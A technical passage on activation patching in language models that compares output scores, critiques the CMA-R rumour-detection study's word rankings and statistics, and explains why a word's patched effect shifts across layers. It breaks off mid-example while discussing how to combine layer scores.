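|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Rome" | 0.900 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.750 |

The effects follow, with natural logarithms and with all other tokens counted as one for the KL divergence:

| Score | Effect of "Colosseum" | Effect of "city" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
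| Probability of "Rome" | 0.019 | 0.029 | city |
| Log probability of "Rome" | 3.00 | 3.40 | city |
| Logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris" | 6.21 | 0.69 | Colosseum |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 2.67 | 2.96 | city |

Restoring "city" makes every city name more likely, including the wrong ones. Restoring "Colosseum" raises the likelihood of "Rome" slightly less, but makes it much more likely than "Paris". Researchers should use the logit difference to explain why the model predicted "Rome" rather than "Paris", and one of the other scores to explain why it predicted a city at all.

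Such reversals also happen in practice. In their factual recall experiment, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers for the subject's last token and for its middle tokens. With noise as the replacement, the last token's total was 1.74 times the middle tokens' total when they scored by probability, but 0.77 times when they scored by logit difference. With swaps, the last token's total was larger on both scores, 4.33 times the middle tokens' total by probability and 1.22 times by logit difference.

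A classifier with two labels avoids this problem. Its probability for one label depends only on the logit difference and rises with it. Probability, log probability and logit difference therefore rank the words of a text in the same order, as long as every patch starts from the same run. The rankings can still differ if each word has its own corrupted run, or if the scores are averaged over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. With two labels, it turns 0.002 into about 0.015 but 0.50 into 0.88. An average of probabilities therefore mostly reflects the texts on which the model was already undecided.

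Probability also cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Scoring by probability missed one of two attention heads that work against the right answer, while scoring by logit difference found both. Ranking input words by probability could likewise miss a word that counts against the model's answer.

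Accuracy and the answer's rank among all predictions change only when a patch pushes the answer past a threshold, so one word can get all the credit just because its patch happened to cross that threshold.

The logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the model. A corrupted run usually gives the rival answer a high probability, and damage makes the output less certain, which lowers the rival's logit and so raises the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several scores, checking the two answers separately, and trusting the logit difference most if the scores disagree.

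This advice fits swaps best because a swapped text has a natural rival answer. Noise, masks and blank vectors don't supply one. To score their noise runs, Zhang and Nanda had to use the rival answer from the matching swap.

### What researchers use now

Many recent papers follow this advice. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes the logit difference as a common choice for studies that trace how a model produces an answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why Llama, Qwen and Gemma models miscount letters, using prompts like "The number of a's in apple is". They changed the word, the letter or both, and measured the logit of the right count minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong counts. They preferred this to a difference in probability because a token's probability drops very quickly once it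 falls out of the top predictions, which makes the measured recovery noisy.

Datta and colleagues then divided each effect by the total effect, as Hase and colleagues did. This can't change the order of the words within one text, but it affects averages over texts, since dividing by a small total effect can turn a trivial change into a huge score. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs of prompts in which the alteration lowered the logit difference by more than 0.5.

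The output score needs another adjustment when an answer has several tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens in a number and compares the right number's total with a rival's. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference alongside the log probabilities of both answers, so a reader can see whether a patch made the right answer more likely or only made the wrong one less likely.

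Other researchers still use noise and plain probability. Park and Jo added noise to the subject's tokens at the strength Meng and colleagues used, and measured the share of the lost probability that restoring each state recovered. This let them use one procedure for ordinary decoders and masked diffusion models. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, added noise to whole passages in which a source describes its methods, to see how much those passages affected a Qwen model's estimate. Noise is easier to use on long passages because nobody has to write a replacement with exactly the same number of tokens.

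Kulumba and colleagues advise checking any replacement against an alternative. For a word ranking, this could mean testing each word with two or three replacements. If "Colosseum" ranks first whether "Louvre" or "Parthenon" replaces it, its rank probably doesn't depend on the choice of replacement.

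## How did the rumour-detection study rank words from seven layers?

In *CMA-R* (causal mediation analysis for rumour detection), Tian, Zhang and Lau (2024) used patching to explain how classifiers judge rumours on Twitter. They ranked the tweets in a news story by their effect on the label, then merged the word rankings from seven layers into one list.

### The classifiers and the data

A rumour, in this research, is a claim that nobody has verified when it starts to spread, so it may turn out to be true. The classifiers assign probabilities to the labels true, false and unverified. Their input is either one source tweet with its comments or a story, which is a group of source tweets about the same claim with all their comments. In one story, a Twitter user posted that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola, and Essien later denied it.

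All three classifiers use encoders. The one-tier transformer joins the tweets into one long string and feeds it to RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. The two-tier transformer runs BERT on each tweet separately, then feeds the resulting vectors to a second transformer.

The most accurate classifier was DUCK, a design from an earlier paper by the same researchers (Tian, Zhang and Lau, 2022). BERT processes each reply together with the tweet it answers, so that the model can detect agreement or rebuttal. A graph network then passes information along the reply links, and the average of the resulting vectors represents the conversation. On one dataset, this gave an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.83 when BERT processed each tweet by itself.

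The classifiers learned from PHEME, a collection of Twitter conversations about nine news events in 2014 and 2015, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Sydney siege. Kochkina, Liakata and Zubiaga (2018) released this version of the dataset in *All-in-one*. It has 6,425 source tweets with comments, of which 2,402 are rumours (1,067 true, 638 false and 697 unverified).

Tian and colleagues give its size as 29,387 source tweets in one place and 6,245 in another. The smaller figure is probably 6,425 with two digits swapped, because 6,425 plus the 98,929 comments they list equals the total that Kochkina and colleagues report. For some tests, Tian and colleagues also trained the classifiers on two other sets of labelled rumours, Twitter15 and Twitter16.

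The test stories came from *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016). Once the facts had emerged, journalists on the research team grouped the tweets into stories and labelled each story. For true and false stories, they also marked the tweet they judged had settled the matter, which Tian and colleagues call the turnaround tweet. Only 46 of their 240 stories had one, because the decisive information often appeared outside Twitter or after tweet collection had ended.

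They write that the classifier hadn't "seen" any of the stories because no source tweet appears in both datasets, but this doesn't follow. Both datasets cover the same nine events, and the training data include 14 conversations about Essien and Ebola, all labelled "false". A classifier could learn from them that this rumour was false without training on any tweet in the test story. That might inflate its accuracy on the stories and make names like "Essien" more influential than they would be for a new rumour. The overlap doesn't directly help find the turnaround tweets, because the classifiers never trained on labels marking them.

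### From tweets to words

To rank the tweets in a story, Tian and colleagues masked one source tweet at a time, together with its comments, and measured the total effect:

$$TE(t) = D\big(y(x),\ y(x_{\text{mask } t})\big)$$

Here $y$ stands for the three output probabilities, and $D$ is a distance between their values before and after the change. The tweet with the largest distance ranks first. This step only edits the input, so it involves no patching.

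Patching comes in when they rank the words. The clean run reads the full text and the corrupted run reads the masked text. They copied the hidden state at one word's position and one layer from the corrupted run into the clean run:

$$IE(w,\ell) = D\big(y(x),\ y(x;\ h_w^{\ell} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_w^{\ell})\big)$$

The tilde marks the state from the corrupted run. The researchers repeated the patching for every word, one layer at a time. A 25-word tweet therefore requires 25 × 7 = 175 patched runs across the seven layers.

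This method tests whether each word is necessary, so it may give low scores to the words of a thread where dozens of replies call the same claim fake.

At the embedding layer, the patch should give the same output as masking that one word. In DUCK, however, a word can appear at many positions. BERT reads the source tweet once with each direct reply and once paired with itself, so with 30 direct replies, each word of the source tweet appears at 32 positions. Tian and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the states at all of them. If they replaced only one, 31 intact copies remained, and the score may greatly understate the word's influence.

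### Two distances

Vig and colleagues could use a ratio because they compared only two outcomes. With three labels, Tian and colleagues needed a distance between distributions, and they used two. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ before the intervention and $q_k$ is its probability afterwards, the formulas as printed are

$$T_1 = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k| \qquad\quad T_2 = e^{\max_k \log \max(p_k/q_k,\ q_k/p_k)}$$

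$T_1$ is the total probability that moves from some labels to others. $T_2$ is the largest factor by which any label's probability rises or falls, because the exponential cancels the logarithm.

Suppose the probabilities of "false", "true" and "unverified" change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Then

$$T_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.3 \qquad\quad T_2 = \max(1.75,\ 2,\ 2) = 2$$

The two distances can rank words differently. Take an invented tweet, "Essien denies having Ebola", with the same starting probabilities, and suppose that patching three of its words at the embedding layer gives these results:

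| Word | Probabilities after patching | $T_1$ | Rank by $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Rank by $T_2$ | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| denies | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.30 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Ebola | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.08 | 3 | 5.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Essien | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.10 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |

Tian and colleagues add the two ranks, so "denies" comes first with the lowest sum. "Ebola" comes second because without it the probability of "unverified" falls from 0.10 to 0.02. $T_2$ depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so this small drop counts as a fivefold change.

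Neither distance has a sign, so a reader of the merged list couldn't tell whether a word counts for or against the label. In this example, "Ebola" counts against the label, because losing it makes the classifier more confident that the story is false. Losing "denies" makes the classifier less confident.

The printed formula for $T_2$ can't give a value below 1, but Tian and colleagues report average total effects of 0.12, 0.19 and 0.55 for the three classifiers. They took both distances from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), a paper on classifying similar people similarly, which defines the second distance as a logarithm without the exponential. In the example above, that distance would be log 2, or about 0.69. So they probably used the logarithm rather than the printed formula.

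A natural logarithm still doesn't fully explain the figures. *Fairness Through Awareness* shows that $T_1$ can never exceed $1 - e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the logarithmic distance. This limit also holds for averages, so the reported values of $T_2$ would limit the average $T_1$ to 0.11, 0.17 and 0.42, but the reported averages are 0.27, 0.30 and 0.73. The ranking of the words is unaffected if the researchers computed any quantity that rises with the printed $T_2$, because the method uses only the ranks.

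DUCK's average $T_1$ of 0.73 is odd. Tian and colleagues describe it as an average over source tweets and stories, which would mean that masking a typical thread usually changes DUCK's answer. Many tweets would then look decisive, and part of the effect could come from the masks themselves.

### Adding up the layers

After ranking the words at each layer, Tian and colleagues summed the rankings from the embedding layer and the first six transformer layers. If $r_\ell(w)$ is the rank of word $w$ at layer $\ell$, with both distances already combined, the rank sum is

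$$R(w) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{6} r_\ell(w)$$

The word with the lowest total is the most important. The invented ranks below continue the Essien example:

| Word | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| denies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Essien | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

"Ebola" now ranks first, although "denies" had the larger effect at the embedding layer, the only layer where the score reflects a single word. If the sum had stopped after layer 1, "denies" would have ranked first with the lower total, 2 against 4. If it had stopped after layer 3, the two words would have tied at 6.

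Tian and colleagues don't specify whether they first combined the two distances into one ranking per layer, as here, or added all 14 rankings directly. The two procedures can give different lists, because re-ranking at each layer discards how far apart the words were.

### Do the top tweets match the journalists' choice?

For the test against human judgment, Tian and colleagues counted how often the top-ranked source tweet was the turnaround tweet. They compared masking with three other ways of scoring tweets: attention weights, a gradient method, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the text. These are the accuracies on the 46 stories after training on all the datasets:

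| Classifier | Masking (CMA-R) | Gradients | Attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tier | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Two-tier | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| DUCK | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Picking a tweet at random would be right with probability 0.05, which corresponds to about 20 source tweets per story. Three older systems that use attention to explain their labels scored between 0.09 and 0.28.

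The chance rate of 0.05 implies a larger dataset than the one Tian and colleagues link to, the *PHEME rumour scheme dataset* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2016), which holds 330 conversations. Zubiaga and colleagues count 132 of these conversations in the 41 stories that have a decisive tweet, or about three per story. Random guessing would then succeed at least 0.3 of the time, as often as attention did with DUCK. The study may instead have used the 2,695 rumour conversations from which the 330 were sampled.

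With DUCK, masking found the turnaround tweet in 32 of the 46 stories and gradients found it in 22. With the one-tier classifier, the counts were 20 and 17. Tian and colleagues report that masking was significantly better in every comparison, with a p-value of 0.029 against gradients for the one-tier classifier. But a standard test of two proportions that treats each story as one observation gives a p-value of about 0.5 for that classifier, so the three-story lead could easily be due to chance. The same test gives about 0.03 for DUCK. The published test may have compared repeated runs instead, which would measure how stable the result is on these stories rather than whether it would hold for new ones.

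An appendix splits the results into true and false stories and counts only those that the classifier labelled correctly:

| Classifier and stories | Correctly labelled | Masking | Gradients | LIME | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUCK, all training data, true | 23 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| DUCK, all training data, false | 15 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| One-tier, PHEME only, true | 17 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
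| One-tier, PHEME only, false | 11 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

With the one-tier classifier, masking's lead came entirely from the false stories. On true stories, it tied with gradients and LIME at four out of 17.

The DUCK rows also conflict with the headline result. They imply that masking found 14 turnaround tweets among the true stories and 9 among the false ones, 23 in total. The headline figure is 32, so the other nine would have to come from stories that DUCK labelled wrongly, but there are only eight of those. Unless the two sets of figures come from different runs, at least one must be wrong. On the 38 correctly labelled stories, masking found 23 turnaround tweets and gradients found 19, a much smaller gap than the headline 32 to 22.

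Tian and colleagues take the results as evidence that causal relations explain a model's decisions better than correlations do. The experiment doesn't test this, because agreement with journalists is evidence only that an explanation is plausible. The results do suggest that masking is more likely than attention or LIME to pick out the tweet that journalists considered decisive, and that with the best classifier it is probably more likely than gradients to do so.

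### Could long threads inflate a tweet's effect?

Tian and colleagues masked each source tweet together with all its comments, so masking removed more text from threads with many replies. For the other methods, they averaged the scores over the words or posts in a thread, which removes most of the advantage longer threads would have. Some of masking's lead could therefore come from thread length rather than from measuring causal effects.

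DUCK's design makes this plausible. If the 2024 version still averaged the vectors of all $N$ posts, masking a thread of $n$ posts changes that average by

$$\Delta z = \frac{n}{N}\,\overline{\Delta h}$$

where $\overline{\Delta h}$ is the mean change per post in the thread, leaving aside any effect on other threads. Zubiaga and colleagues collected about 12 replies per rumour conversation, so a story with 20 source tweets might have 260 posts. A thread of 52 posts would then move the average four times as far as a thread of 13 with the same mean change.

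This would help masking find the turnaround tweet only if turnaround tweets tend to have long threads. Some indirect evidence suggests they don't. Zubiaga and colleagues found that early tweets supporting an unverified rumour got by far the most retweets. If replies follow the same pattern, the longest threads belong to early tweets, and length would have made masking less accurate. Tian and colleagues could have settled this by always choosing the tweet with the longest thread and measuring how often that was right, or by masking the source tweet without its comments.

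Masking the tweet alone would also show whether the classifier relied on the tweet that the journalists marked or on the replies to it. Zubiaga and colleagues found that people argue more about a rumour's truth after somebody has resolved it, especially if it was false, and that many of them then deny it. Masking a turnaround tweet with its comments may therefore remove many denials at once. The results for a classifier that mostly counted denials could then match the journalists' choice even if the turnaround tweet had little effect on the classifier.

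The one-tier classifier may have had the opposite problem. In 2022, Tian and colleagues cut its input at 384 tokens, which left room for no more than 60 comments on average. If the later study used a similar limit, much of a 260-post story never reached the model. Masking a tweet beyond the cut has no effect, so the method would have missed any turnaround tweet there.

### Nobody tested the word ranking

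All these accuracies are for tweets, which Tian and colleagues ranked by masking the input. They checked the seven-layer word ranking only by looking at examples. In the Essien story, they highlighted the top words and judged several in the turnaround tweet to be intuitively critical. But they had no human rationales for comparison, and they didn't remove the top words to see whether the label changed. They also didn't rank the words with gradients or LIME, so it's unclear whether a simpler method would have highlighted the same ones.

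The researchers don't explain why they used six transformer layers, which is half of the 12 in the version of BERT that DUCK uses. They also didn't compare the rank sum with the embedding layer alone, all 12 layers, or another way of merging scores. A separate experiment on the most influential neurons found much larger indirect effects in early layers, plus a small bump in the middle layers of DUCK and the two-tier classifier. This might be a reason to favour early layers, but a rank sum ignores effect sizes and gives layer 6 as much weight as layer 0.

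No later study seems to have rerun the word ranking, though several have tried to explain rumour classifiers in other ways. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024) also scores the posts in PHEME conversations, but keeps the sign of each score and then summarises the posts that support the classifier's label. *CausalMamba* (2025) learns a graph of how a rumour spreads and looks for the nodes whose removal would disrupt it most. Its causal claims are about the rumour's spread, so they don't help rank the words a classifier relied on.

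The closest successor is the method in Chin and Lee's *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025). They pass a label's score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer until every token has a share. If a token supports more than one label, they remove it and rerun the graph network. They keep the token in the explanation only if removing it lowers the predicted label's logit more than any other label's. This separates words that favour the predicted label from words that matter to the task in general, which the unsigned distances in CMA-R can't do. Chin and Lee tested whether their explanations were faithful to the classifier on three rumour datasets, whereas Tian and colleagues had tested agreement with journalists.

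## Why does a word's measured effect change from layer to layer?

The seven rankings that Tian and colleagues added together don't all measure the same thing. A patch at layer 0 replaces one word, but a patch at the same position at layer 6 replaces whatever the model has stored there by then, which may include information from other words. Other positions may also already hold copies of the word's own information.

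### What a patch replaces

Adding up the steps from one layer to the next gives the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a_i^{k} + f_i^{k}\right)$$

The activation at a word's position is the word's own embedding plus the sum of everything that attention and the feed-forward networks have added since. This sum is empty at layer 0 but has twelve terms at layer 6, where a patch replaces all of them along with the embedding.

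A patch can also come too late to have much effect. By layer $\ell$, attention may already have copied information from position $i$ to other positions, and overwriting the state at $i$ doesn't undo those copies. A position therefore has a large effect at layer $\ell$ only if its state differs between the two runs and something later in the model still uses that difference.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives an example from Phi-2, a small decoder. The model continued a prompt about a hot dog with "too spicy for the child". The paper then reports what happened when single hidden states came from a version about a cold dog instead:

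| Position patched | Patch at layer 2 | Patch at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | still about food | still about food |
| "dog" | "panting heavily" | still about food |
| "was" | still about food ("the hamburger") | "shivering in the cold" |

"Hot" had no effect at any layer tested, although it makes "dog" mean a food, because attention in the first transformer layer had already copied its information to "dog". Later layers copied the combined meaning to "was", the word from which the model predicts the continuation.

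If two prompts differ only in that one has "hot" where the other has "cold", a ranking would put "hot" first at layer 0, "dog" first at layer 2, and "was" first at layer 20. All three measurements are correct, but only the one at layer 0 identifies the word that changed.

### Pieces of a word join first

Tokenizers cut many names and rare words into pieces, which the model has to join before it can use the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B does this. They split words that normally have a single token, such as "poor", into two pieces, "po" and "or". They then compared the hidden state at "or" near the end of the network with the state that the intact word produces. For "poor", the two states were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.91. For "error", split into "err" and "or", the similarity was only 0.48, so the model had largely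 failed to rebuild the word.

"Error" ("err" + "or") and "poor" ("po" + "or") end in the same piece, so any difference between them at "or" must have come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "error" and replaced the attention output at "or" with the output from "poor", one layer at a time. In the first transformer layer, this had no effect. In the second (layer 1 in their numbering, which starts at zero), it closed 53% of the gap between the original run and a successful run on "poor", averaged over thousands of such pairs. No other single replacement closed as much.

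Two controls suggest that this is specific to joining pieces of a word. Inserting the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. The patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs of words with the same ending, like "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

Attention only delivers the first piece, and the feed-forward network in the same layer combines the pieces. "Folder" and "food" can both start with the piece "fo". For pairs like this, replacing the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while replacing the feed-forward output closed 53%.

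How quickly the first piece loses its effect matters most for a ranking. In all twelve decoders that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the first piece closed most of the gap at the input and less and less in later layers. In models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention depend directly on the distance between two tokens, the effect was mostly gone after about three layers. In models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, the first piece remained essential until somewhere between layers 5 and 8.

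Longer words take more layers to gather their information in the last piece. In Llama 2, the last piece held at least 80% of the relevant difference after three layers if the word had two pieces, and after seven if it had six. The middle pieces pass information along, and each can partly make up for the loss of another. In words with five pieces, corrupting all the middle ones together did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from corrupting them separately. Corrupting one piece at a time would therefore underestimate their effect.

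BERT and RoBERTa also learn absolute positions. If they behave like the decoders in that group, the classifiers in the rumour study were still joining word pieces for much of the six layers Tian and colleagues included. Nobody seems to have checked this for encoders. Busigin and Pinter tested only words they had split artificially, because they needed the intact word for comparison. Models could process a name like "Essien" differently, since a tokenizer may have no single token for it.

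Patching all the pieces of a word together largely solves this problem, because the word keeps its score while the information moves between its pieces. It doesn't help once the information moves to the next word.

### Phrases gather at their last token

In the factual prompts of Meng and colleagues, restoring the state at the subject's last token helped most at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL's 48. On average it won back 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points that the noise had cost the right answer, or nearly half. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make the effect only 6.5 points. The same figure appears there for the feed-forward networks, whose effect was 6.6 points, so it's probably a slip.)

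The last token of a name has an advantage in a decoder because it is the first position that can draw on the whole name. At "Space", the decoder has no access to the next word, which could be "Needle" or "Shuttle". In an encoder, every position can draw on the full name from layer 1, so there is less reason to expect the information to gather at the last token.

Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject, to test whether restoring the subject's last token had helped so much because it was the last token with noise on it. The effects became somewhat smaller but stayed concentrated at the subject's last token.

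They also found that the state at this token holds different information at different layers. They restored it as before, but kept the feed-forward networks at that position at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. So in the lowest layers the position holds little more than the name, which is useless for the prediction until the feed-forward networks have processed it. By the middle layers it seems to hold facts about the subject too. A high score at layer 15 therefore partly measures the effect of facts the model has retrieved about the Space Needle, not just the effect of the name in the input.

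This makes a word ranking from the middle layers easy to misread. If "le" comes first for the Space Needle prompt, that only shows that the model has stored information about the tower at that token, not that the syllable matters more than "Space". In the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues even found negative average effects for states before the last subject token, meaning that restoring the beginning of a name made the right answer slightly less likely.

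### Information reaches the final position

Once other positions hold a copy of a word's information, the word's own position matters less. The neuron experiments by Vig and colleagues are consistent with this. At the profession word in "The nurse said that", the neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the embeddings and the first hidden layer. The effects then fell, apart from a small rise in the middle layers. Attention heads had their largest effects in the middle layers, mainly layers 4 and 5 of the 12 in GPT-2 small, as one would expect if the model moves information about gender between words in those layers.

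Vig and colleagues couldn't see effects that had moved away from the profession word, so their neuron results don't show that early layers are more important than later ones. The decline also isn't universal. When they replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects in GPT-2 medium were spread much more evenly over the layers.

Patching every position shows where a word's effect moves between layers. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gave models an active sentence, such as "the linguist will see the student", followed by a passive version that they had to complete with "linguist". Copying in states from a sentence with a different subject, such as "actor", changes the right answer. In all three decoders tested, the position where a patch worked moved from the subject in the early layers to the final token in the late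 ones.

The effect of a short function word can also move from the word's own position to the final token. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to choose "able" or "unable" for the gap in sentences like "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run". Replacing "yet" with "so" reverses the right answer. In Llama, copying the state at "so" into the run with "yet", or the other way round, changed the model's choice in the early to middle layers but not later. Patching the final token had little effect in the lower layers, but flipped the choice at around layer 15 of 32.

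The test set had only 30 sentences, and the paper reports effect sizes only in graphs. Bhattacharyya and Wein also write that swapping states in still higher layers can't reverse the answer. That may be true of the attention outputs, but it can't be true of every complete hidden state at the final token, because the model computes its answer from the last layer's hidden state at that token.

Sometimes the information seems to disappear on the way. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images with a letter. Only two positions in the text ever changed the answer when patched alone: a word naming a shape, and the colon at the end of the prompt. What they carried depended on the layer:

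| Position | Layers | What the patch transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Shape word | up to about 19 | the question being asked |
| Shape word | around 20 | an intermediate result that the paper calls a pointer (36% of cases) |
| Colon | 23 to 29 | the same pointer (79% of cases at its peak) |
| Colon | from 30 | the answer letter |

No token between the shape word and the colon had any effect by itself. The paper concludes that several tokens together carry the information from the shape word to the colon.

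*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports something similar for a prompt of 34 tokens. Patching attention in layer 18 had no visible effect at any single position, but a clear effect when the patch covered all 34 positions at once. Sorting the scores from such a layer would still produce a ranking of words, but the differences between them might be little more than noise.

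### Averages hide the prompts that break the pattern

The idea that a phrase's information gathers at its last token comes mostly from averages over many prompts, but a word ranking is usually about a single prompt. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 prompts only the last token of a name has an effect, in the other 200 only the first token does, and the effect is always 10 points. The average is 8 points for the last token and 2 for the first, so the heatmap shows the last token well ahead, even though the first token matters more in one prompt out of five.

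These numbers are invented, but the exceptions are real. In the appendix to their paper, Meng and colleagues show several:

- For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" was decisive, while restoring the state at the end of "Electric" had a negative effect.
- For the maker of Windows Media Player, it was "Windows".
- For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mainly "Madame", presumably because the title suggests France.
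- In one prompt about a musician, no part of the name stood out, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing".

In the first two cases, "Mitsubishi" and "Windows" are enough to identify the answer without the rest of the name. The layer where the effect peaks also seems to vary between prompts. Restoring the last subject token recovers about 11 points instead of 8.7 when the best layer is chosen separately for each prompt, though choosing the highest of many noisy values would raise the figure somewhat even if the peak layer were the same for every prompt.

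Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, also object to the division between two sites that Meng and colleagues had described. The first site was the feed-forward networks at the subject in the middle layers, and the second was attention at the last token in the late layers. Niu and colleagues reproduced this division in the average for facts, but found a weaker feed-forward effect at the late site too. They write that many individual traces don't show the division at all, but don't say how many.

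In tests of grammar, even the averages changed. For agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these students"), the two sites were no longer distinguishable. For agreement between subject and verb, the effects of the feed-forward networks peaked in layers 30 to 35, later than those of attention, which peaked at about layer 25. So the layer that works best for ranking words in factual prompts may work poorly for another task.

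The heatmaps for facts also don't measure how much the content of the relation words matters, because those words received no noise. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the words "is in the city of" matter as much as "The Space Needle", since "Seattle" would be the wrong answer if they were replaced with "was designed by".

In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added the noise to the relation words instead, and the largest effect moved to those words. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of a feed-forward network or an attention layer had an average effect of 2.23 percentage points at the last relation token and no more than 0.06 anywhere else, including at the subject.

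Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works out the relation at its last token, "of". But that token was also the last in the prompt, where the effect has to end up in any decoder. We therefore can't tell from their figures whether "of" matters as a word or only because it comes last. The figures also can't be compared with the 8.7 points for the subject, because they are averages over all layers and come from restoring parts of a layer rather than whole hidden states.

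### Later layers favour later words

If information always moves towards the end of the prompt, words near the end should score higher in later layers whatever they mean. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured this positional bias by moving a ten-word window through a text one word at a time. Each word they counted appeared once at each of the ten positions, so averaging over the words left only the effect of position.

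If importance were spread evenly across positions, the last two would get 20% of it. In four decoders, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, they got 30 to 40% in the early layers. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer nearly all the importance was on the last word. The first positions had a smaller advantage that shrank after the early layers.

These profiles were almost the same, with correlations above 0.99, for stories, encyclopedia articles, scientific texts, and even a text with its words in random order. Much of a word ranking at a late layer may therefore be the same for any text of that length. One could check this by shuffling the words and ranking them again. If the same positions rank highest, the ranking depends little on the words themselves.

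Rahimi and colleagues used gradients rather than patching, so their percentages may not hold exactly for patching, though the direction should. They also found that function words such as "the" and "of" gained more importance from being near the end, while nouns, verbs and other content words kept more of their importance at the beginning.

### How far up do scores still belong to words?

For encoders, the best evidence comes from Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*. In a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify film reviews, they found the vocabulary token whose embedding was closest to each hidden state. In one review, the state at "ashamed" stayed closest to its own embedding up to layer 9. In the last layer, many positions were closest to "scenery", a word that doesn't occur in the review.

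Conti and colleagues conclude that positions become hard to match to their words from about layer 8, and that the first layers can stand in for the input in explanations. This somewhat supports using the first six layers in the rumour study. But a state can resemble its own word and still have its effect because of another word. For example, the state at "dog" in Phi-2 might well be closest to "dog" at layer 2, even though it mattered because of "hot".

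The link between a score and a single word weakens gradually across layers. At layer 0, each score measures the effect of replacing exactly one word, including its interactions with the other words in later layers. In the next few layers, most scores probably still mainly reflect the word at their position, with exceptions such as "hot dog" and names split into several tokens. In the middle layers, a high score is better read as the score of a phrase that includes the word at that position. The effect of the phrase's meaning in context appears mostly in the scores of one or two positions, while the other words that produced that meaning score low.

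In later layers, the ranking mostly shows where the model stores its answer. For example, if a BERT classifier predicts the label from the [CLS] token at the start of the text, patching any actual word after the final layer has exactly zero effect, so any ranking of the words there is arbitrary.

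## How can scores from several layers be combined into one ranking?

Patching each word at each layer from 0 to 6 gives seven rankings, which often disagree. Getting a single ranking requires choosing one layer, combining the scores from several, or patching several layers in the same run.

### Five rules and one example

Let $e_\ell(w)$ be the effect of patching the hidden state at word $w$ after layer $\ell$, and let $r_\ell(w)$ be the word's rank at that layer. Four of the options use these single-layer results:

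$$\text{one layer: } e_k(w) \qquad \text{sum: } \sum_{\ell} e_\ell(w) \qquad \text{maximum: } \max_{\ell}\, e_\ell(w) \qquad \text{rank sum: } \sum_{\ell} r_\ell(w)$$

The mean effect is the sum divided by the number of layers, so it puts the words in the same order as the sum. The fifth option is a joint patch, which replaces the word's states at layers $a$ to $b$ in a single run:

$$J(w) = s(\text{clean run}) - s(\text{clean run with corrupted } h_w^{a}, \ldots, h_w^{b})$$

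Suppose a BERT classifier labels the review "the film: not good" as negative, and patching each word lowers the probability of that label by these invented amounts:

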